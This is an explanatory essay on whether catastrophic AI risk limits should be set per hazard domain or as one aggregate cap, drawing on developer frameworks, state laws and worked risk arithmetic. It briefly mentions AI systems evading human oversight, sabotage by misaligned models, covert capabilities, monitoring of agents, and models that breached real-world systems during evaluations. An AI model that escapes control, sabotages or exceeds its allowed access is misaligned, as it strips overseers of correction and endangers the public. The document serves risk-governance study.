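# Separate limits for each hazard domain or one limit on the total catastrophic risk from AI

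## Limits on AI risk and what they apply to

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the governments that regulate them, have begun to set limits on the catastrophic risk they will accept. They usually sort this risk by hazard, most commonly into biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous AI systems. A limit can apply to each hazard separately or to all of them together. If a regulator caps each of these four hazards at a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a developer exactly at all four caps complies with the rules, but the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4 in 10,000, a figure that nobody may have chosen or even calculated. If the regulator instead caps the total at 1 in 10,000, the combined risk from the four hazards has to stay within that limit, however it is divided among them.

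These numbers are invented. Most limits that AI developers use contain no probability, which makes it harder to see that the same question applies to them.

### Risk, hazard domains and pathways

Risk management standards define "risk" in different ways. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect human life. The EU AI Act defines risk in much the same way. The choice of definition affects what a limit applies to, since under ISO 31000 a company could count a delayed product launch as a risk, as well as an epidemic.

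A hazard domain is a group of harm scenarios that an assessor treats together. Participants at a meeting during the AI Action Summit in France observed that developers often set thresholds for three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and autonomy. The OECD's blog post on the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, calls this an emerging consensus, but developers still divide the domains differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one category for biological and chemical capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also combines the two, but sets one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon and another for helping well-resourced teams develop novel ones. These divisions affect how much total risk a per-domain limit permits. If the regulator in the opening example merges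 the biological and chemical domains and keeps the cap at 1 in 10,000 per domain, the permitted total drops from about 4 to about 3 in 10,000, even though no safeguard has changed.

Each domain contains pathways, which are chains of events that lead from an AI capability to a harm. For example, a model finds a flaw in hospital software, a criminal gang uses it to shut down the hospital's systems, and patients die. Some pathways pass through more than one domain, such as when attackers use a model to break into a laboratory's computers and steal the data they need for a biological weapon.

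Pathways are also where the numbers come from, when there are any. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from deliberate misuse one pathway at a time:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. For example, a pathway with 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $1 million of damage per success has an expected harm of $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm rises to $30 million, and AI accounts for the extra $20 million. The total harm that AI contributes is the sum of these differences over all pathways.

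Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of single events that kill a given number of people or more. Hazardous industries have numerical criteria for individual and societal risk. These three measures can rank the same activities differently. An activity that kills one person every year has the same expected deaths per year as one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years, but only the second adds to the frequency of very large disasters.

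### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) told the 166 experts they surveyed that a threshold is a predefined point above which further mitigations are necessary. Thresholds differ in the quantity that must be measured.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The standard example comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration wants the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to stay at or below one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. Some people count the safeguards as part of the threshold, and others as the response to crossing it. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a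 threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

Compute is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do, and a model's capabilities only roughly indicate how much harm will follow. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter. Risk thresholds directly address what people care about, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate risk from frontier AI, because past incidents are few and new kinds of failure are likely.

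Capability thresholds are the compromise, and the forum found them to be the most common type in developers' safety frameworks. Nine of twelve published policies had them, according to Anterola and colleagues' summary of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open unprecedented new ones. In summer 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Partly because of this evidence, and partly because of a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.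 The threshold affected these decisions even though the company's account of them, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), contains no estimate of the probability of harm.

The boundary between the types is not always clear. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes a risk without quantifying it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even though the two describe roughly the same danger. Anthropic recommends that developers of models past its weapons thresholds make a strong argument that their users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it leaves what counts as significant to judgement.

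Developers can also use a risk threshold indirectly. They decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push the risk past that point, and from then on test for those abilities. The experts in the survey gave this mild support, averaging 0.56 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They more strongly supported letting risk thresholds inform deployment decisions (1.22). They averaged 0.00 on a strict rule against deploying any system over the threshold, mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates.

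Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, cannot be added together. This matters for the choice between separate limits and a combined one. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even less like a probability of harm, since one way to meet it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Each threshold allows some risk, and those risks do have a total, but to calculate it someone would first have to convert every threshold into likelihood and severity.

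### What has to match before limits can be compared or added

Two numerical risk thresholds may be impossible to compare unless several things match, starting with the harm they cover. "Catastrophe" in the opening example could mean many things. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI developers, set the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says in its policy that it deliberately does not adopt the statutory definitions. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of the harm defined in the state laws is very different from the same limit on the harms Anthropic describes.

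Loss estimates in the same unit can still measure different things. Anterola and colleagues' cyber model uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Both are annual figures in dollars, but the first is about thirty times the second because it is global and includes unreported losses and organisations' spending on defence. Neither is comparable to the measure in SB 53, which counts property damage from a single incident.

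Limits also differ in the period they cover. The aviation figure is per flight-hour, so for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year it comes to about 3 in a million a year. AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. A cap of 1 in 10,000 per model allows a developer that releases ten models a year about ten times as much yearly risk as a developer that releases one. A yearly cap of 1 in 10,000 allows a total risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 over a decade if it is fully used each year.

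A limit can apply to one model, to everything a developer does, or to the whole industry. If ten developers each stay within 1 in 10,000 a year, and their risks are separate, the industry's risk can reach about 10 in 10,000. Anthropic gives this gap between company and industry as the reason it rewrote its policy. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The newer ones separate what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do, on the ground that the overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers". A limit on a model also requires an assumption about who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that equals 1 for a model open to the public through the developer's own servers. The factor is below 1 if access is restricted,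 and it can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, which lets anyone copy the model and remove its protections.

Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether it applies to total or marginal risk. Total risk is all the risk from the activity. Marginal risk is the increase a model causes over a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes developers who measure against a fixed point in the past from developers who measure marginal risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world that has only the best models of 2023. A baseline that moves with the technology makes the measured increase smaller. If ten models in a row each add 1 in 100,000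 to the yearly risk, and the developer compares each with a world that already contains the one before, every model stays within a marginal limit of 1 in 50,000. Together, though, they raise the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 over the original baseline.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it covers the risk before safeguards or the residual risk that remains once they are in place. A capability threshold typically marks the point where the danger would be too great without further safeguards. A cap like the one in the opening example makes most sense for residual risk.

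### The Seoul commitments and the three answers

Much of the current demand for thresholds goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and to check whether a model had breached or was approaching them. They would develop and deploy a model further only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds, and would not develop or deploy it at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below them.

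The day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and planned to work on identifying such thresholds themselves. They named two sources of severe risk: AI systems that help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and AI systems that evade human oversight.

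Neither document specifies whether the limits should be separate or combined. The companies wrote of "thresholds" in the plural, which fits a list of limits by domain. But they also allowed themselves to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, and an estimate of the total risk from a model would qualify. The expert survey does not answer the question either. Respondents on the whole rejected "a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks" (−0.67), but that question was about how many tiers of risk there should be, for instance whether to add a lower threshold for risks so small that nobody need act on them. They wanted different risk thresholds for different harms (1.22), but the examples were deaths and economic damage, either of which can result from hazards in any domain.

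A developer or regulator can set per-domain limits, each of which applies to one hazard domain regardless of the risk in the others. It can instead set an aggregate limit, which caps the combined risk from all the domains it covers. It can also set both, so that a model must stay within each domain's limit and the limit on the total.

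## The case for a separate limit in each hazard domain

Of the three answers, separate limits are the closest to what AI developers already do. The main argument for them is that some risks are much easier to estimate than others. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack at 2 to 4 in 100,000, but can only place the yearly chance of a catastrophic loss of control between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The total would be between about 2 in 100,000 and about 1 in 1,000. If a regulator caps the total at 1 in 10,000, nobody can tell whether the developer complies. If the regulator instead caps cyber risk at 5 in 100,000, the developer is within that limit, however likely loss of control is.

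Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) make a version of this point in their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which is separate from the OECD's post of the same title. They treat division by domain as optional, since a regulator could also set one threshold for deaths of every kind. But they think that separating deaths from biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks may let regulators quantify the risks that have better data or estimation methods. It may also help companies set capability thresholds, which usually concern a single domain. It also suits governments, because different departments may hold the information about different risks.

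### Evidence, experts and safeguards

Autonomous AI behaviour has no established method of assessment and, unlike weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, no history that assessors can study, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). This affects what evidence a developer can offer. Testers can check whether a model helps novices make a known biological weapon by comparing how novices do on parts of the task with and without the model. No such comparison is available for misaligned AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that pervasive, severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Someone qualified to judge the novice experiment may be unable to assess these claims.

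Much of the relevant information is also secret, and different people hold it. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many malicious actors there are and what they want. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. With separate limits, a cybersecurity agency and a nuclear regulator can each check the limit in its own field without first pooling what they know.

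The domains may also need different kinds of limits. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and the total risk where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. This distinction matters little, because the risk of such an escape without AI is zero, so the increase equals the total. It is harder to choose one time period for every domain. Twelve months would fit a company's yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, and a limit that counts only the harm within twelve months would miss the harm from such a weapon. A regulator with separate limits can give biology a longer period and leave the other domains at a year.

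Safeguards also differ by domain. Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around its protections to guard against people who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends restricting what AI systems a company uses internally can reach, reviewing their code and monitoring what they do to prevent sabotage by those systems. A team responsible for a biological limit knows which tests to run and which safeguards to strengthen when the results are bad, whereas a team that learns only that the company's total risk is too high does not know whether the problem is in its own area.

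### How one threshold can stop work by itself

OpenAI did not need an estimate of biological risk, or of total risk, to apply its cybersecurity limit to its model Astra. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. By 1 September it had more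 evidence and, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

The suspicion alone was enough to stop some of the work, as a limit should. But OpenAI also concluded from the events of that summer that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023. Several of the new measures address much more than attacks by users. For example, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The cyber threshold helped OpenAI recognise the need for change, but many of the changes were not specific to cyber.

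Separate limits also prevent a developer from offsetting a higher risk in one domain with lower risks in others. Suppose the regulator in the opening example replaces its four caps of 1 in 10,000 with a single cap of 4 in 10,000 on the total. A developer could then bring cyber, chemical and autonomy risk close to zero and accept a biological risk of nearly 4 in 10,000, about four times what the biological cap allowed. If every estimate were right, the total risk would be no higher than the four caps together allowed.

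Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that there is enough uncertainty for them to do so plausibly. Under a limit on total risk, the easiest way to make room for a risky biology model might be to argue the loss-of-control estimate down from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which would be very hard to disprove. With separate limits, lowering that estimate would not let the developer take more biological risk. The developer could still underestimate the biological risk itself, but people who know the subject would have more evidence to check that estimate against. Koessler and colleagues suggest making underestimation harder by having each assessor estimate only one step, such as acquiring, formulating or releasing a biological weapon, so that no single assessor determines the result.

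### The domains and thresholds in use

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum with published frameworks in June 2025. All six covered at least two of the three consensus domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber threats and autonomous behaviour. The forum considers a risk suitable for these frameworks if AI increases it more than existing tools such as search engines do, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible.

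The forum also found that developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", is an ordinary capability threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer uses the second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to train the model further or release it. The second threshold is closer to a limit on residual risk.

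OpenAI has two lists of domains. Its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has three tiers for each domain except manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still exploratory. A model is in the second CBRN tier if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is in the third if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

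In early December, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, as current. It has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two are for weapons, and the higher one applies when a model can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers misaligned AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research.

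According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since the rewrite described earlier, the most demanding safeguards have been only recommendations for the whole industry. A team that crosses a threshold still knows what to work on, but it has less reason to expect that anyone will make it stop.

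Neither company limits total risk. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the residual risk, it reviews the tiers for each category and adds safety margins, but describes no step that combines the categories. Anthropic comes closer, because every three to six months it publishes a report that must assess each threat, then the overall risk, and then whether the benefits justify that risk. But its policy does not specify how much overall risk would be too much.

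### How precisely developers state what they will accept

A separate limit is only useful if people can tell when a developer has exceeded it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as part of a wider review for the organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

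All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the reviewers' term for a company's own risk threshold, usually because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The reviewers argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets its acceptable level of risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders cannot easily challenge that level or notice when it rises.

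These scores have limitations. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the reviewers, and it measures young companies against industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and they published before Anthropic and OpenAI released the current versions of their documents. Little seems to have changed on this point, though. OpenAI's 2026 framework rules out deployment if residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but gives no number for them.

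This is a problem for the argument that separate domains allow numerical limits where the data are good, because cyber is a natural place to look for such limits. OpenAI writes that its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates, and that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. Yet its published tiers contain no probability of harm in any of these domains. Defenders of separate limits can reply that a capability threshold can be useful without such a probability, and Astra supports them. But then separation is giving developers a clear trigger for action rather than a measured limit on risk.

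### Whether the thresholds are equally strict

Koessler and colleagues warn that any developer that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may unknowingly accept much more risk from one capability than from another. They give autonomy and persuasion as an example. Safety work then goes to the wrong place. Suppose a developer's biological threshold in effect allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, its cyber threshold allows 20 in 100,000, and a year's work by one safety team could halve either risk. The team would cut the annual risk by 0.5 in 100,000 if it worked on biology and by 10 in 100,000, twenty times as much, if it worked on cyber. But the developer is within both limits, so nothing prompts it to compare the two reductions.

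Companies can set very different thresholds for the same hazard. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, compares OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months, with Anthropic's twofold one. The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before a model crossed OpenAI's threshold. This comparison doesn't show that either company is stricter in one domain than in another. But the post also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's published safety documentation on GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators, so domains can differ in scrutiny as well as in thresholds.

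Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds indirectly, as described earlier, to derive the capability thresholds. If a company does this in every domain from the same acceptable level of risk, the capability thresholds should be about equally strict. They concede that a company could also allocate its safety work consistently by estimating the risks without setting any risk thresholds.

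Supporters of separate limits can also argue that unequal limits are sometimes right. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser threshold. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and a regulator might accept somewhat more cyber risk for that reason. The line is harder to draw in biology, where the skills that speed up drug discovery can also help people make weapons. But this argument only justifies inequalities that somebody chose, not ones that nobody has noticed.

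To find those, someone has to compare risks across domains, but the case for separate limits began from the claim that some of these risks are too uncertain to add up. Rough estimates may be enough for some of these comparisons. If each estimate in the example above is right to within a factor of three, the two errors together could shrink the twentyfold gap between biology and cyber to about twofold, but not reverse it. Comparisons with a loss-of-control estimate that runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 are hardly worth making. Separate limits are therefore easiest to check against each other in the domains that are already best understood.

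### Who draws the boundaries

Developers also decide where one domain ends and the next begins, and which hazards get a limit at all. OpenAI's two lists differ. The 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework included nuclear and radiological risks only as a topic for further research and excluded persuasion, while the Frontier Governance Framework covers all three. AI self-improvement has its own category in the Preparedness Framework but is part of loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework.

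Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which is a bigger difference. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its cyber threshold. Axios reports that Anthropic has since found evidence that its own models breached real-world systems during evaluations. Anthropic says its policy is meant to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other documents deal with its other obligations. That is a reasonable way to write a company policy, but it means that evidence of the same ability can stop work under OpenAI's framework and cross no cyber threshold under Anthropic's. This doesn't show that a company has redrawn a boundary to escape a limit, but it does show that one could do so without breaking its own rules.

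One reply is that developers do not have to be the ones who choose the domains. OpenAI's longer list is in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, which suggests that outside rules can add hazards that a company would otherwise handle elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's four features could also serve as a common test for which hazards to include, although the forum's members are the developers themselves. A limit on the total would not remove the problem either, because someone would still have to decide which hazards count towards it. If a developer leaves manipulation out of its total, the limit does not cover manipulation, just as a set of separate limits without a manipulation cap would not.

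Moving the line between two domains doesn't affect a limit on the total, but it can change what separate limits permit, as the earlier example of merging the biological and chemical caps showed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, a threshold should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. A regulator that split one domain into two equally risky halves would then set the cap for each at half the original, so nobody could gain by redrawing the lines. To set caps this way, the regulator needs some idea of how much risk it would accept overall, because each cap is a share of that total.

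## The case for one limit on the total

If each cap is a share of a total, a regulator could limit the total directly and let the developer divide it. People exposed to AI have a good reason to prefer this, because separate caps can stop a safer developer while allowing a more dangerous one. Suppose a regulator caps the yearly chance that a developer's models kill a given person at 4 in a million in each of three domains. A developer whose risks are 4, 4 and 4 in a million complies, although its total is 12 in a million. Another whose risks are 1, 1 and 5 in a million breaks the third cap, although its total is only 7 in a million. A limit of 10 in a million on the total would stop the first developer and allow the second.

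The argument assumes that a death counts the same whatever caused it. Risks can still differ in how easy they are to reduce and in whether some benefit makes them worth taking. Ziosi and colleagues report that traditional risk management already combines individual risks before anyone accepts a system, sometimes with a weighted sum and sometimes with methods that account for links between the risks. AI developers, by contrast, mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and their frameworks often leave out how the risks combine.

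### Splitting a category

Splitting a domain can raise the total risk that separate caps allow, but it doesn't change a limit on the total. Suppose the cap on cyber risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a developer persuades the regulator to treat attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids as three domains, each with its own cap of 1 in 10,000. The permitted cyber risk triples, although the models and their safeguards haven't changed. If every pathway had its own cap, a thousand independent pathways could each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk and comply, and the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

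Philosophers have found the same problem in rules that let people ignore very small risks. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) points out that a risk can be small enough to ignore in every local area and still be almost certain to kill someone in the whole population. For example, if a chemical gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, a town of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of losing anyone, but a thousand such towns can expect ten deaths. If each town decides separately that 1% is negligible, nobody considers the ten expected deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss which risks to ignore and set aside limits on which risks to accept, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

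Their argument is also a problem for a limit on the total. They reject thresholds for ignoring risks because they think such a threshold would have to cover the whole population over time, including the effects of chemicals that nobody has introduced yet, and that no ordinary decision-maker could apply it. A yearly limit on four AI hazards is much easier to apply, but only because it leaves a lot out. A developer that can't gain by splitting hazards might still gain by splitting its risk between years, or between companies if each has its own limit.

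Shrinking the caps in proportion, as already described, works only if the regulator notices every split and knows roughly how much of the risk falls in each part. With a limit on the total, the regulator doesn't need to do either.

### Spending on safety where it reduces the most risk

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds can use the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company can then set its thresholds at the same level for different risks, which they think would make its spending on safety consistent if done well. Common units make the comparison possible, but equal thresholds are usually not the cheapest way to reach a given level of total risk.

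Let rᵢ be the risk that remains in domain i, and Cᵢ(rᵢ) the cost of the safeguards that keep it there. The developer's problem is to

minimise C₁(r₁) + C₂(r₂) + … + Cₙ(rₙ), subject to r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R

where R is the limit on the total. Suppose that at the current division, removing one more small unit of risk costs 10 in cyber and 2 in chemistry. The developer can relax its cyber safeguards by one unit, which saves about 10, and spend 2 on removing one unit of chemical risk. The total risk is the same and the developer has saved 8. It can repeat this kind of swap until the last unit of reduction costs the same in every domain:

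−Cᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ for every i

Here Cᵢ′ is the rate at which the cost in domain i changes as more risk is allowed, and λ is the cost of the last unit of risk reduction, which is the same in every domain. Cᵢ′ is negative because laxer safeguards are cheaper. This division is the cheapest one as long as each further reduction in risk costs more than the one before.

Suppose there are four domains, and holding the risk in domain i to rᵢ costs aᵢ/rᵢ, so that halving the risk doubles the cost. Let aᵢ be 1 in three of the domains and 9 in the fourth, and let the limit on the total risk, R, be 1 in whatever unit the regulator uses. The last unit of reduction in a domain costs aᵢ/rᵢ², which is equal across domains only if each rᵢ is proportional to the square root of aᵢ. The square roots are 1, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 6, so the cheapest way to divide the limit is 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2.

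| | Equal caps: risk | Cost | Cost of last unit | Best division: risk | Cost | Cost of last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three cheaper domains | 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 1/6 | 6 | 36 |
| The expensive domain | 1/4 | 36 | 144 | 1/2 | 18 | 36 |
| All four domains | 1 | 48 | | 1 | 36 | |

Equal caps cost a third more for the same total risk. If a developer instead spent the full 48 in the best way, it could bring the total risk down to 3/4, a quarter less than the equal caps allow.

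A regulator that knew these costs could set four separate caps of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 and get the same result. But developers usually know more about the costs than regulators do, and the costs change. If a new safeguard lowered the fourth domain's a from 9 to 1, the best division would become 1/4 each, at a cost of 16. A developer still bound by the old caps would pay 20. A limit on the total would let it adjust without waiting for a new rule.

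The derivation assumes that each safeguard works in a single domain. Some safeguards, such as better protection against the theft of model weights, work in several, which strengthens the case for one limit on the total. Under separate limits, a developer that is comfortably within three of its four limits gets no credit for reducing those three risks further, so it may reject a shared safeguard that would be worth its cost if all four reductions counted.

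No comparable cost data exist for AI safeguards, but in other fields the cost of achieving the same benefit can vary widely. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for the control of toxins. Medians don't show the cost of saving one more year of life, but a gap of nearly 150 times suggests that moving money between these areas could save more lives. Tammy Tengs and John Graham later calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most effective measures, or save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less a year.

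Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found serious problems with that calculation. Of the 90 environmental measures it covered, the US Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79. Tengs and Graham treated at least 59 of the measures that no agency had required as if they were at least partly in effect, so some of the money they proposed to move was not being spent. They also ignored every benefit except the number of lives saved.

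The second mistake would be easy to repeat with AI. A developer that minimises its own costs under a limit on the total will count its engineers' time and its lost sales. It has less reason to count the harm to a biologist whose legitimate question its model refuses to answer. If refusing biology questions loses the company little money but does a lot of harm to medical research, the division of the total that costs the developer least will be too strict on biology, and the developer will use the risk it saves there to take more risk in other domains.

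### How California and New York define catastrophe

Two US state laws already measure catastrophe by its outcome, with the same figures for every cause they cover. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

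- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

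New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's two figures, three causes and exclusions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

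Both laws therefore apply the same measure of harm to a biological attack and an escaped model, but the cause still matters. If criminals direct a model through every step of a billion-dollar cyberattack, the model is acting under human supervision, so the attack doesn't seem to fit the second item on the list. A weapon made with the model's expert help fits the first item however closely people supervised the model. The definitions also do very little to combine harms. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls short of both thresholds, and so do ten separate incidents that kill ten people each.

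More importantly, the definition of catastrophic risk identifies the harms that matter, but neither law limits how probable those harms may be. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows that New York also leaves the thresholds to developers. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a bill from May 2026, would go further by having a state office set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028 to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", but it doesn't define what level is unreasonable.

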